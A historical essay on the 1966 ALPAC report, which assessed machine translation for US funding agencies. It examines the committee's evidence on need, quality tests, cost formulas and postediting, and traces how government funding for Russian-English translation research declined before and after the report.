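# The 1966 ALPAC report: how a US committee judged machine translation, what happened to its funding, and what this teaches about judging AI

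## Machine translation before 1966 and the committee appointed to judge it

*Language and Machines* (1966), usually called the ALPAC report, is a US National Academy of Sciences study of whether computers could usefully translate foreign languages and what research the government should fund. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a small group of scientists led by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the report. The committee saw little practical promise in machine translation, and most US government funding for it then ended. The report is now often cited as an example in arguments about exaggerated claims for artificial intelligence.

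Machine translation (MT) is translation by a computer program. Research began in earnest after July 1949, when the mathematician Warren Weaver sent some two hundred acquaintances a memorandum proposing it. In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired its first MT researcher, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who later became the field's best-known critic. When the first MT conference met at MIT in June 1952, the equivalent of about three people worked on the subject full-time. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) estimates that there were between 200 and 250 worldwide by the end of 1958.

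### Dictionaries, rules and editors

A typical translation program of the 1950s consisted mainly of a bilingual dictionary and a set of rules, both written by hand. An operator typed the foreign text onto punched cards. The program looked up each word, or its stem and ending separately, and copied out the English equivalent. Because many words have several equivalents and English often needs a different word order, linguists attached code numbers to the dictionary entries. A code directed the program to a rule, which specified the neighbouring entry to check before choosing an equivalent or changing the order.

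In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins works through several examples from a small Russian-to-English system of 1954. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". In the phrase for "magnitude of angle", the program split the word *ugla* into *ugl-* and *-a*. A code on the stem made the program look at the next entry, the ending, whose number, 222, selected the second equivalent, "angle". Another code on the ending made the program print "of" before the noun. For the form *uglya*, it printed "coal". The program never classified a word as a noun or a verb, or worked out the structure of a sentence.

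Raw output is a machine's translation before anyone corrects it. The committee reproduced raw output from four mid-1960s systems that had translated parts of a Russian article on space biology. One system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Another translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". A third printed alternative translations side by side instead of choosing one, as in its reference to scientists from various countries "of the world/peace".

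Postediting is the correction of machine translations by a person who usually knows the source language. The Russian-to-English service at the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD) in Ohio became fully operational in February 1964. That summer, its computer translated about 100,000 words every working day, and posteditors corrected the output.

In machine-aided translation, a person writes the whole translation with help from a computer. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, a translator read through an English text and underlined the terms he was unsure of. An operator punched those terms onto cards, and the computer printed a glossary of their German equivalents for that document.

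The committee counted a process as machine translation only if it produced useful text without human translation or editing. The FTD service did not meet this definition. The committee called it "human-aided machine translation" in one passage and, less consistently, "machine-aided translation" when it compared costs. Any service that employed posteditors therefore counted as evidence that machine translation did not yet exist, however many people used its translations.

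The definition had a basis in the field's own aims. Hutchins argues in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* that from the mid-1950s most researchers had aimed for fully automatic translation of human quality and regarded postediting as a stopgap. In his view, the committee found that the field had failed by its own criteria.

### The demonstration of 7 January 1954

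Much of the early confidence in machine translation came from one afternoon's publicity for an experiment by Georgetown University and IBM. Léon Dostert, who had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, ran Georgetown's language institute. He went to the 1952 conference as a sceptic but left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. He persuaded IBM to collaborate. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, devised the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program.

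On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed more than sixty Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content." A few were more ambitious, including one about international understanding and political questions. The system had 250 dictionary entries and six rules. The next morning, the *New York Times* and other major papers reported the demonstration on their front pages.

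Dostert called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the Wright brothers' first flights, and cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. But he also forecast that machine translation in important areas of several languages might well be a fact in "five, perhaps three, years". He thought about a hundred rules would be enough for a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

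The experiment gave little support for such figures. The dictionary held only the words that the chosen sentences required. No sentence was a question, contained a negative or had a subordinate clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Some of the coding fitted one sentence and little else. To produce "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the program had to choose between "appears" and "constitutes" for a single Russian verb. It chose correctly because of a code on the word before the verb, "compounds", although the subject of the verb is "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". He does not think the demonstration was a fraud, because the program really ran and, with more dictionary entries, could have translated other chemistry sentences of the same few patterns. He sees no such prospect for the general-interest sentences.

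The committee later printed eleven of the 1954 sentences after the four samples about space biology, and remarked that the older output was more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this perhaps a major flaw of method, since it compared general-purpose systems working on unprepared text with a demonstration built for a closed list of sentences. The objection is fair if the comparison was meant to show decline. But the committee said that the earlier text was "simple, or selected", and it seems right to conclude, as the committee did, that results on such text had been "deceptively encouraging".

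### Why the agencies wanted Russian in English

The sponsors mainly wanted to read Soviet science. In 1960 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the available Russian scientific and technical literature came to about 780 million words a year, and that translators were putting about 53 million of those into English. *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), a report to Congress by the House Committee on Science and Astronautics after four days of hearings, gives both figures. By then the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic science, were all paying for research on machine translation.

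Rivalry with the Soviet Union added to the pressure. Soviet researchers had taken up machine translation in 1955, by their own account on the basis of what they had learned about the Georgetown experiment. In 1960 a CIA witness told Congress that the Soviet programme was considerably larger than the American one.

In *Machine Translation*, the witness Paul Borel (1960) listed seven reasons for the CIA's interest, including the growing volume of publications and the uneven quality of contract translators. He also cited speed, since a human translator averaged at most 2,600 words a day and a computer translated between 3,000 and 50,000 an hour. Borel told Congress that the CIA had never asked for perfection. It wanted a usable product soon, possibly "far short of a perfect translation", and he expected a machine with a posteditor to outproduce a translator working alone. The committee's definition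 later set a higher standard.

Some claims about need deserve caution. The most dramatic estimate in the House report was that translating only the critical intelligence material would take more than fifty times the existing pool of translators. That estimate came from a survey made for IBM, which in April 1960 was proposing an automatic translation facility to the CIA.

### Bar-Hillel's objection

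Doubts about full automation date from the start of the research. Bar-Hillel (1953) already thought fully automatic translation of high accuracy "out of the question in the near future". He later gave an argument for this doubt in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). He asked how a program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Translation dictionaries do not contain this knowledge about the sizes of things, and a program would not find it by examining more of the surrounding text.

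Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge. He answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know indefinitely many facts that they infer rather than store, and nobody had a serious scheme for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

The example shows that dictionaries and grammar rules cannot determine the meaning of some ordinary sentences. The claim that no imaginable program could do so is weaker, because it is a forecast based on what programmers knew how to do in 1960.

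Bar-Hillel still wanted research to continue. Since a translation service of human quality would need a posteditor in any case, he wanted researchers to look for the best division of labour between editor and machine. He thought commercial centres of this kind had a serious chance within a few years. But Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among "a small but apparently growing minority" who held that fully automatic translation would never match qualified human translators. Oettinger (1963) blamed "overzealous propagandists" for the dream of full automation and agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique. Anthony Oettinger joined ALPAC within a year.

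### The committee

By then, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the NSF had funded the research for about a decade. They set up a Joint Automatic Language Processing Group to coordinate their programmes, and the group soon felt it needed outside technical advice. In October 1963 the director of the NSF, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three agencies to appoint an advisory committee. The committee, which the same agencies funded, first met in April 1964.

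Pierce sent the finished report to the president of the Academy on 20 August 1965, but it was not published until November 1966. Another Academy committee reviewed it in March 1966 and feared that readers would take it as a reason to end support for computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) as well. Pierce therefore wrote an additional statement defending that research, which appeared at the front of the volume with a letter dated July 1966.

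Seven names stand on the membership list, though no more than six people served at once. Besides Pierce they were:

- John B. Carroll of Harvard, a psychologist, who designed the committee's main test of translation quality;
- Charles Hockett of Cornell, a linguist, who resigned in December 1964 because of other obligations;
- Eric Hamp of Chicago, also a linguist, who joined in February 1965;
- Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, a computer scientist whom Hutchins describes as a researcher in artificial intelligence;
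- David Hays of the RAND Corporation, a former MT researcher;
- Oettinger of Harvard, who had built an automatic Russian-English dictionary under the Air Force's first MT contract in 1954.

Hays and Oettinger were the two committee members who had worked on machine translation, and according to Hutchins both had left the field disillusioned with its progress. Nobody on the committee was still trying to make it work, which is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the committee did hear from people who were still trying. Jules Mersel of the Bunker-Ramo Corporation appeared in June 1964. Garvin, who had moved from Georgetown to Bunker-Ramo, appeared in March 1965, as did Winfred Lehmann of the University of Texas and Gilbert King of the Itek Corporation, who had developed the Air Force's system while at IBM.

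Their evidence was less favourable than one might expect. King said that Itek planned a translation service with posteditors. Garvin, who had devised the rules for the 1954 demonstration, and J. C. R. Licklider of IBM each said he would not advise his company to open such a service. Victor Yngve, who led the MT project at MIT, wrote to Pierce that machine translation without postediting "serves no useful purpose" at present.

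After the report was published, the Georgetown project's director, R. Ross Macdonald, complained that the committee had never discussed the subject with the project's members and should have looked harder at the institutions already using machine translation. The witness list includes nobody from Georgetown, which supports his first complaint. Yet the committee's main evidence that machine translation did not exist was that Georgetown had resorted to postediting in 1962, after eight years of work. The committee should have heard from the project before citing it this way, though Garvin's and Yngve's testimony makes it doubtful that a hearing would have changed the outcome.

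The committee decided that an agency could justify paying for research in automatic language processing on either intellectual or practical grounds. The intellectual case was that the field was challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission. The practical case required a clear promise of early savings, substantially better performance or meeting an operational need. The committee judged machine translation mainly on practical grounds because much of the work had a practical aim.

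The committee used the intellectual ground to recommend money for computational linguistics, which it wanted the government to support "as science", so Hutchins goes too far in writing that it rejected this ground. For machine translation, however, it chose the practical ground, and that choice settled which evidence would count. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but could not say when. On the intellectual ground this was a reason to continue, and the committee agreed that researchers should press on "in the name of science", but success at some unknown date counted for almost nothing in a practical comparison with translators the government could already hire. The choice matched what the CIA had told Congress it wanted. It suited the NSF less well, whose director had told the same hearings that the problem would require years of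 intensive research.

The committee concluded that, by a practical standard, there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was "in immediate prospect".

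## How the committee tested need, quality and cost

The committee treated translation as a service the government was already buying, and asked whether machines could improve it. To answer that, it had to find out whether agencies were short of translations, how well people could read machine output, and how much that output cost when readers' time was included.

### Need

The sponsors had judged the need for translation by how much Russian text went untranslated. The committee looked instead at requests for translations, and concluded that translators were already covering "all the Soviet literature for which there is any obvious demand".

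The committee's best evidence on need came from the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that bought translations from specialists working part-time at home. JPRS had about 4,000 translators under contract, used only about 300 in an average month, and could double its output immediately. The US Employment Service in Washington had 523 translators on its rolls and, when the committee asked, no requests for a full-time translator.

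The committee also wrote to 45 information offices, most of them in government, that had told a House committee that a lack of translators limited their work. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly confirmed the problem. Seven of the nine blamed a lack of authorised posts, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. ALPAC considered this a budget problem that research on computers would not solve.

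Government research administrators disputed the finding when they met in Washington in January 1967. Titus reports in *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation* (1967) that they considered skilled technical translators, if anything, scarce. The Air Force had advertised two vacancies nationwide, failed to fill them and eventually lost the posts. The 523 names included freelancers who could not take full-time work, immigrants on visitors' visas and bilingual people whom nobody had tested on technical documents.

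The objection to the rolls seems sound, and one of the committee's appendices supports it. The Labor Department recorded openings for translators in Missouri in every month of 1964, and attributed such repeated listings to difficulty finding qualified people. The JPRS figures are stronger evidence because they describe people already under contract. But only 35 percent of the pages JPRS published in fiscal year 1964 were scientific or technical, so not all of its idle translators were available to translate Russian physics. Federal translators earned about $6,850 a year on average, while the median for government scientists was $9,000, so the empty Air Force posts may have been due to low salaries as much as to a shortage of translators.

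Counting requests also misses people who would read more if translation were cheaper or faster. The committee knew that demand for one programme's free translations was five times the supply, but dismissed this by arguing that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That is a reasonable answer to a claim of urgent need, but it doesn't address delay. A Defense Department research organisation told the committee that slow responses to special requests were hampering its work, and the committee itself listed speed among the "crucial problems" of translation.

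### Quality

*An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966), the main test of quality, compared six English versions of a Russian book on cybernetics, *Machine and Thought*. Three were machine translations, one was a published human translation, and two were quick human translations, apparently dictated.

Carroll picked 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. His 36 raters were 18 Harvard science undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 people who read scientific Russian well. Each rater judged all 144 sentences, but saw each in only one of the six translations. The raters saw the sentences in random order and did not know which translation each came from.

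A rater first scored how intelligible a translated sentence was, from 1 ("hopelessly unintelligible") to 9 ("perfectly clear and intelligible"), and timed himself with a stopwatch. He then read the Russian original or, if he knew no Russian, a carefully made reference translation, and scored how much it added to what he had already understood. A high second score meant the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

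The undergraduates gave the published translation a mean intelligibility score of 8.30 and the two quick ones 8.21 and 7.36. The machine translations scored 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On this scale, 5 means the general idea is intelligible "only after considerable study". Every human translation did significantly better than every machine translation, and the scores for lost meaning gave almost the same ranking.

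The results varied a good deal from sentence to sentence, which the averages don't show. One machine translation of a question about when a mechanism counts as an automaton ended with "the law/right to call the given mechanism by the automatic/slot mach. machine". The undergraduates spent about 25 seconds on that sentence and 7 on the published translation. Another Russian sentence meant that by no means every machine is an automaton, but the published translation had "each machine is far from being called an automaton". The undergraduates found this easy to read and then discovered that it had misled them. One machine translation had "by far not every machine is called automatic machine", which is clumsier but closer to the original.

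The experiment gives a convincing ranking of the translations, but it shows less about whether a specialist could use the machine output, because the raters saw isolated sentences. Carroll chose this method because he thought each translated sentence should at least convey its core meaning on its own. A physicist reading a whole paper in a familiar field would have much more context.

A study for the Air Force came closer to that situation, and the committee quoted its preliminary results for physics and earth sciences. In *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*, Orr and Small (1967) gave 384 graduate students in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering whole journal articles to read, with multiple-choice questions after each page. Every student read some articles in human translation, some in raw machine output from the Air Force's FTD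 service and some in postedited output.

In physics, students answered 83.6 percent of the questions correctly with human translations and 75.6 percent with raw machine output, and worked 21 percent more slowly with raw output. The committee reported that their "comprehension level" was 29 percent lower with raw output. This figure combines the losses of speed and accuracy already given, because it measures correct answers per ten minutes, which fell from 7.47 to 5.30. A physics student who took the extra time gave about a tenth fewer correct answers. In electrical engineering the loss of accuracy was larger, at 17 percent.

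Orr and Small called the raw output "surprisingly good" and suggested that training people to read it might replace expensive postediting. The committee cited the same study after writing that raw output made "slow and painful reading". Both descriptions fit the data. Students could have got a quarter of the answers right by guessing, so the true loss of understanding was somewhat larger than the scores suggest. But experts had checked and corrected the human translations beforehand, which made them a demanding standard.

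### Cost

To compare prices, the committee imagined an agency whose analysts read 11 million Russian words a year. It estimated that JPRS would translate this for about $240,000, outside contractors for $350,000 and the agency's own translators for $440,000. Postedited machine translation would cost about $400,000, and raw output only about $80,000. The economic case against raw output therefore depended on the time that people lost in reading it. The committee expressed this in a formula:

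S = CH − CM − WN(TM − TH)

The symbols, with the values the committee used, are:

- S, the saving from using raw output, in dollars per 1,000 words;
- CH, the cost of human translation per 1,000 words, which was $21.60 at JPRS;
- CM, the cost of raw output per 1,000 words, which was $7.63 for typing in the text, running the computer and printing;
- W, the cost of a reader's time, including benefits, which was $10 an hour;
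- N, the number of readers;
- TM and TH, the hours needed to read 1,000 words of raw output (0.16) and of human translation (0.08).

With one reader, raw output saves $13.17 per 1,000 words ($21.60 − $7.63 − $0.80). Each additional reader costs another 80 cents, so the saving falls to 37 cents with 17 readers and becomes a loss of 43 cents with 18.

One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90 percent of the documents it translated. The committee counted each copy as one reader and calculated that relying on unedited machine translations would cost its hypothetical agency $1,257,597 a year.

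The appendix contains several arithmetic errors, none of which affects the conclusion. The National Academy of Sciences printed a loss of $40.13 for 80 readers, but the formula gives $50.03. The figures for 175 and 615 readers are also slightly wrong. An analyst who earned $12,000 for 220 days' work earned $54.55 a day, not $60. Using the correct daily rate would move the break-even point to about 19 readers.

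The assumed reading time matters much more. The committee took it from Carroll, who had found that raters took about twice as long "to read and rate" machine-translated sentences. The raters had to make sense of disconnected sentences and score each one. The students in the Air Force study read whole articles, and machine translation slowed them much less.

If "21 percent slower" means a lower reading speed, the break-even point rises from 17 or 18 readers to about 66. If it means 21 percent more time, it rises to about 83. Orr and Small's published times support the first interpretation, since their physics students needed 27.3 percent more time, which is equivalent to a 21 percent lower speed.

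The committee's calculation also contains an inconsistency. Prices are per 1,000 Russian words, but reading times are per 1,000 English words, and the committee assumed elsewhere in the appendix that a Russian text grows by 35 percent in translation. Correcting this makes slow reading more expensive, which strengthens the committee's case. The table below applies the committee's formula with and without the correction. Neither the committee nor Orr and Small made these calculations.

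| Extra time needed for raw output | Break-even readers, committee's units | Break-even readers, units corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (committee, from Carroll) | 17 to 18 | 13 |
| 27.3 percent (Orr and Small, physics) | 64 | 47 |
| 26.4 percent (Orr and Small, earth sciences) | 66 | 49 |
| 14.9 percent (Orr and Small, electrical engineering) | 117 | 87 |

The lower three rows probably make machine translation look better than it was. The students' times include reading and answering the questions, which were the same for every translation, so the slowdown on the text itself must have been larger. The true break-even point probably lies between the first row and the others.

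If all 175 recipients read a document, raw output loses money in every row. But the number of copies is a poor guide to the number of readers. The committee suspected this, since it recommended research to prevent the production of translations "that are never read". If one recipient in ten reads the document, there are 17 or 18 readers, and raw output roughly breaks even on the committee's original figures.

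The formula also omits the costs of misunderstanding, which would count against the machine, and of waiting, which would count against the slower service. The committee acknowledged that the fairest comparison was with an equally rough human product, such as an uncorrected dictated translation, but it had no prices for one. A cheaper human alternative would lower the break-even point. The formula was a sensible way to price bad output, but its result depended on how much that output slowed readers and how many readers there were, neither of which the committee had measured under working conditions.

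### Postediting

To see how much work postediting involved, the committee sent 23 translators two excerpts from *Machine and Thought*. They translated the 1,135-word excerpt from scratch, corrected a machine translation of the 765-word one, and timed themselves.

The mean speed was 8.7 words a minute for both translating and postediting. Twelve translators were faster at postediting and eleven were slower. Eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one gave an answer between "easier" and "about the same". Postediting raised the output of the four slowest translators by 37 percent and lowered that of the four fastest by 34 percent. Of the 20 who answered a question about pay, 11 said they would postedit regularly at a lower rate than they charged for translation, and one more would do so if no ordinary translation work was available.

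In the main text, the committee summarised this by saying that postediting "took as long as translation". It gave far more space to R. T. Beyer's account in *Physics Today* of a separate attempt at postediting, which he called "most unhappy" and which had saved him no time. Hutchins fairly objects that the committee stressed the negative side of an inconclusive study. An agency with slow translators could have drawn a different conclusion from the same figures. But the experiment was too small to settle the matter, and the committee did not compare the quality of the finished texts.

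The committee's price comparison also needs correcting. It wondered why the Air Force used FTD's postedited translations when JPRS could do the work "for less than half the price". FTD's cost was $36 per 1,000 Russian words, and the JPRS price was $16 per 1,000 English words. Per 1,000 Russian words, JPRS charged $21.60, or 60 percent of the FTD figure. The real gap was larger, because the JPRS price covered overhead and the FTD figure did not. Postediting was still slightly cheaper than using FTD's own staff translators, who cost $40 per 1,000 Russian words.

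FTD was also slow. Its machine translations took 109 days on average, or 44 days for urgent documents, while JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days. The computer accounted for little of the cost. According to a study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, postediting made up 31 percent of the cost, and assembling the final pages with their figures and equations made up another 40 percent.

The committee's claim that JPRS translations were also better has weaker support. Six science editors and the owner of a translation agency ranked ten documents by how well they read, five from JPRS and five from FTD. JPRS documents took the top three places, and the five together scored 2,350 points, against 1,500 for the five from FTD. But one of the FTD documents was an unedited rough draft by a human translator, and it came last by a wide margin. Without it, the average gap per document shrinks from 170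 points to 115. The documents also covered different subjects, from lasers to farming, and the judges did not check them against the Russian originals.

The committee ran a Mann-Whitney test and found no significant difference between the two groups. It reported this result in the appendix but still called the JPRS translations "superior" in the main text. The ranking suggests that JPRS was somewhat better, but its price and speed are much stronger reasons to prefer it.

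### Old data and the readers at Oak Ridge

Titus thought the report's basic weakness was the age of its evidence. The newest machine translation in the editors' ranking dated from October 1964, two years before publication, and another dated from October 1963, before the FTD service was fully operational. The administrators added that FTD had kept improving its system since 1964 and that the committee had ignored more recent information.

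Much of the delay came after Pierce had submitted the report in August 1965, when the newest sample was less than a year old. Titus gives no measurements of the later improvements, so it is hard to say whether newer samples would have changed the ranking. Still, agencies in 1967 were reading the report as an account of current systems, although it was out of date on FTD's.

Hutchins also criticizes the committee's samples of raw output. Only two of the four systems that produced them, those at FTD and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, were in full operation. The committee did not mention that the other two were experimental prototypes. Nobody had updated the dictionaries for the article. The samples show how these systems handled unfamiliar text, but they are poor evidence of the quality that a maintained service could reach in one field.

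The administrators' best counterexample was the Atomic Energy Commission's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Typists there punched Russian scientific text onto cards, an IBM 7090 computer translated it, and scientists received the unedited output. Titus reports that the grammar left "much to be desired" but the scientists liked the service because it was much faster than human translation.

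This conflicts with the committee's account. The committee knew of two attempts to give analysts raw output and reported that neither was satisfactory. Oak Ridge used the Georgetown system, and Euratom used essentially the same one. The committee had printed a sample from Euratom to show how poor machine translation was, yet scientists at Oak Ridge were choosing to read much the same kind of output. If usefulness to the reader is the test, Oak Ridge had machine translation even by the committee's strict definition.

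The Oak Ridge computer translated only about 200,000 words a year, roughly two days' work at FTD. Its users were satisfied, but that does not show that analysts elsewhere would have accepted the same text. Still, the committee's formula favours raw output when a document has only a few readers. The committee had set that case aside because it thought the volume too small to justify a dedicated computer and staff. Oak Ridge avoided that expense by running translations on a machine it already used for other work.

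## What happened to the money and the research

The committee recommended that the government fund computational linguistics as a science, including "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without". It did not recommend ending research on machine translation. It wanted people who knew modern linguistics to judge research proposals on scientific merit. It also recommended funding practical improvements to translation, such as better ways to measure quality, studies of delays and trials of machine-aided methods. It named no sum for this practical work, but thought it unreasonable "to spend extravagantly on a relatively small business".

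Researchers could therefore still apply for money for translation projects as linguistics, but they could no longer claim that a usable service was coming soon, which had been the main argument for ten years.

Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the report, read it as recommending less support for short-term translation work. His letter of July 1966 introduced an extra statement in which Pierce estimated that one institution could work on computational linguistics on a reasonable scale for $600,000 or $700,000 a year. Pierce thought four or five such centres were justified, at a total of $2.5 million to $3 million a year, mostly from the NSF. He wanted large centres because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". Brooks's committee passed the figure on without weighing it against other NSF programmes.

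The government does not seem to have set up the centres. Martin Kay, a computational linguist who had worked at RAND, wrote in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages* (1973) that nobody had acted on any of the committee's positive recommendations. Some funding for work on language and computers did continue. The NSF renewed a large project at the University of Pennsylvania for two years, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (1969), in *Information Sciences*, still listed a group of language and linguistics contracts for 1968. Kay therefore overstated when he wrote that for almost ten years, any proposal involving language and computers could expect "a swift and categorical refusal". But these were separate projects, and neither Kay nor Titus gives a total for what the NSF spent on computational linguistics after 1966, so it is unclear how much of Pierce's figure the NSF ever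 paid.

Titus also doubted that the country had enough computational linguists to staff four or five large centres. The NSF's total appropriation grew by only $15 million in fiscal year 1968 (National Science Foundation, 1968), and the centres would have taken between a sixth and a fifth of that increase.

### What the government had spent

The committee put past government spending on machine translation and closely related research at $19.8 million. The Department of Defense had paid $11.9 million, the NSF $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million, all of it to Georgetown. Within the Defense total, the Army had paid $1.3 million, the Navy just under $1 million and the Air Force $9.6 million. The National Academy of Sciences printed the Air Force's spending by fiscal year, shown here in thousands of dollars:

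| 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 700 | 800 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 927 | 561 | 600 | 2,045 | 680 |

Later writers often repeat that the United States spent $20 million on machine translation research. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer to the truth. He points out that the $20 million includes $59,000 for the committee itself, about $35,000 for conferences and $101,250 for a research group in Cambridge, England. It also includes $1,362,200 for Zellig Harris's linguistics project at Pennsylvania, which even at the time people did not regard as directly about translation. He estimates that perhaps up to two-thirds of the Air Force money was spent on computer equipment.

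Most of the reduction depends on that last estimate. The other items come to less than $1.6 million and would leave about $18.2 million. Subtracting the full two-thirds of the Air Force money as well gives $11.8 million, slightly below Hutchins's range. That money surely belongs in a total of what the government spent on machine translation, because IBM used government money to help build several special-purpose translation machines, including for Russian. Hutchins's figure is a better guide to how much research the money paid for.

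### The budgets in March 1967

The NSF followed the advice quickly. Titus reports that its Office of Science Information Service had dropped all direct support for machine translation by March 1967. The office's grantees had to apply to the Division of Social Sciences for computational linguistics money, while the office worked on improving existing translation practice. Murray Aborn of the Social Sciences Division expected new applicants, because some researchers were only then learning that the NSF funded such work.

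The Air Force had hardly changed its programme. It was paying for work at Bunker-Ramo, IBM, RAND, the University of Texas and Informatics, and its project director still aimed to translate Russian, Chinese and German by machine. But the programme's reputation had suffered. Articles in trade magazines had created what a Defense spokesman called "a climate of opinion", and officials found it harder to justify machine translation to their superiors.

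The Army noticed little effect from the report. The Navy was considering cuts for fiscal year 1968, but Congress was already pressing it to do less research in general, and Titus thought the report might not affect the decision. The CIA did not disclose its plans, though people in Washington believed the agency agreed with the committee.

Some of the companies and institutes doing the research had already changed direction. Itek had opened a translation centre in New York and closed it within a few months. IBM's remaining language group was smaller and more academic than the one that had built its translation machines. RAND had given up machine translation as an immediate goal. Kay told its trustees in April 1967 that this was partly because researchers knew too little about the methods they would need (*Computational Linguistics at Rand*, 1969).

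### The decline before and after the report

Spending figures show that machine translation research in the United States was already declining before the ALPAC report. Writers often say that the report ended the research. Hutchins (2001), for example, writes in *Machine translation over fifty years* that it "virtually ended" work in the United States for more than a decade.

Air Force spending fell by two-thirds between fiscal years 1964 and 1965, and fiscal year 1965 ended seven weeks before Pierce submitted the report. The 1964 peak may be misleading, since the committee did not explain it and the FTD service began full operation that year. But excluding 1964, spending peaked in 1959 and had fallen by more than 60 percent by 1962.

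The NSF's awards support the same conclusion. The dated grants and contracts that the committee listed add up to about $1.7 million for fiscal year 1964 and $538,000 for fiscal year 1965. Three-quarters of the 1964 sum dates from June 1964 and must have paid for work in the following year, so laboratories would have felt the drop in 1965 and 1966. The NSF may have been holding money back until it had the committee's advice, in which case the committee affected funding before it reported. But Hutchins (2014) writes that the sponsors wanted a committee because they were already increasingly concerned about the lack of progress by 1964.

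Hutchins lists several projects that had also closed, at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee criticised by name, received nothing after 1963. The Harvard date probably marks the end of work on translation rather than the end of funding for research on language, because the NSF awarded Harvard another $240,500 in June 1964.

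Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Winfred Lehmann, who led the Texas project, recalls in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that funding was "abruptly cut off" but that some support continued. He writes that the NSF next showed interest in machine translation in 1985, when it co-sponsored a conference. A project at Berkeley, one of the few new American ones of the 1970s, had to cut back in 1975 for lack of money.

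Kay's account also fits an earlier start. He wrote in 1973 that agencies had been turning down proposals for almost ten years, but the report was then less than seven years old. If he was right, the refusals began before the agencies had the committee's advice. He may not have meant to imply this, since he wrongly dated the report to 1963.

The report most likely turned a decline in funding into a lasting withdrawal. The link is direct at the NSF, where the office that had paid for machine translation stopped doing so within four months of publication. For the Air Force, the evidence from 1967 shows only that the programme had become harder to defend. In 1976 Rudolph Troike, director of the Center for Applied Linguistics, wrote in *The Future of MT* of the "virtual elimination" of government support. He called for a new effort and thought the committee's verdict was not strictly justified,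 but he considered the cut "timely" because the existing programmes had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the 1960s could offer.

### Systran, Canada and Japan

Systran, the best-known machine translation system of the 1970s, was American and came out of the Georgetown project. If the report had set the field back by years, one might expect faster progress where it had less influence. Peter Toma left Georgetown in 1962 and set up a company, Computer Concepts. Hutchins believes that its prototype, a forerunner of Systran, produced one of the four samples of raw output that the committee printed. That sample left about thirty Russian words untranslated. In 1970 the Air Force bought Systran to replace the IBM machine that FTD had used since 1964. The committee had questioned the value of the IBM machine four years earlier.

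Wallace Sinaiko compared the two systems in an informal test that Kay describes. He took a 1,085-word English paper that a professional had translated into Russian, and had FTD's computers translate it back into English, with the older system in 1964 and with Systran in 1971. Systran left more words untranslated (2.3 percent, up from 1.2 percent) but printed alternative translations for fewer (5.3 percent, down from 6.3 percent). An editor then changed about 35 percent of Systran's words and corrected every sentence. Posteditors worked at about 400 words an hour, while human translators had managed about 450. Sinaiko concluded that there had been little progress.

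The test used one short text and counted faults that are easy to count, so it could have missed improvements in grammar or meaning. Its implications for the cuts are also unclear, because progress between 1964 and 1971 would have been small if the methods had reached their limit, but also if nobody was paying to improve them. Kay favoured the first explanation. He thought researchers in 1973 could build a translation system far more cheaply than ten years earlier, but saw little evidence that its translations would be markedly better.

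Customers abroad had different needs from the American agencies, which wanted to read Soviet science and, in the committee's view, already had enough translators. In Canada, a group at the University of Montreal built Météo, which began translating public weather forecasts from English into French in the late 1970s. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns, and translating them seldom requires the kind of general knowledge that Bar-Hillel's playpen sentence did. Canada also had to publish them in both languages every day. The European Commission, which publishes in all its official languages, bought an English-French version of Systran in 1976.

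Machine translation research continued in Japan, although researchers there knew about the ALPAC report. One who joined the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory in 1965 to work on machine translation recalls in the journal of the Asia-Pacific Association for Machine Translation (AAMT, 2022) that the report shocked the world. In 1989, the Japan Electronic Industry Development Association (JEIDA) published a point-by-point reply to it.

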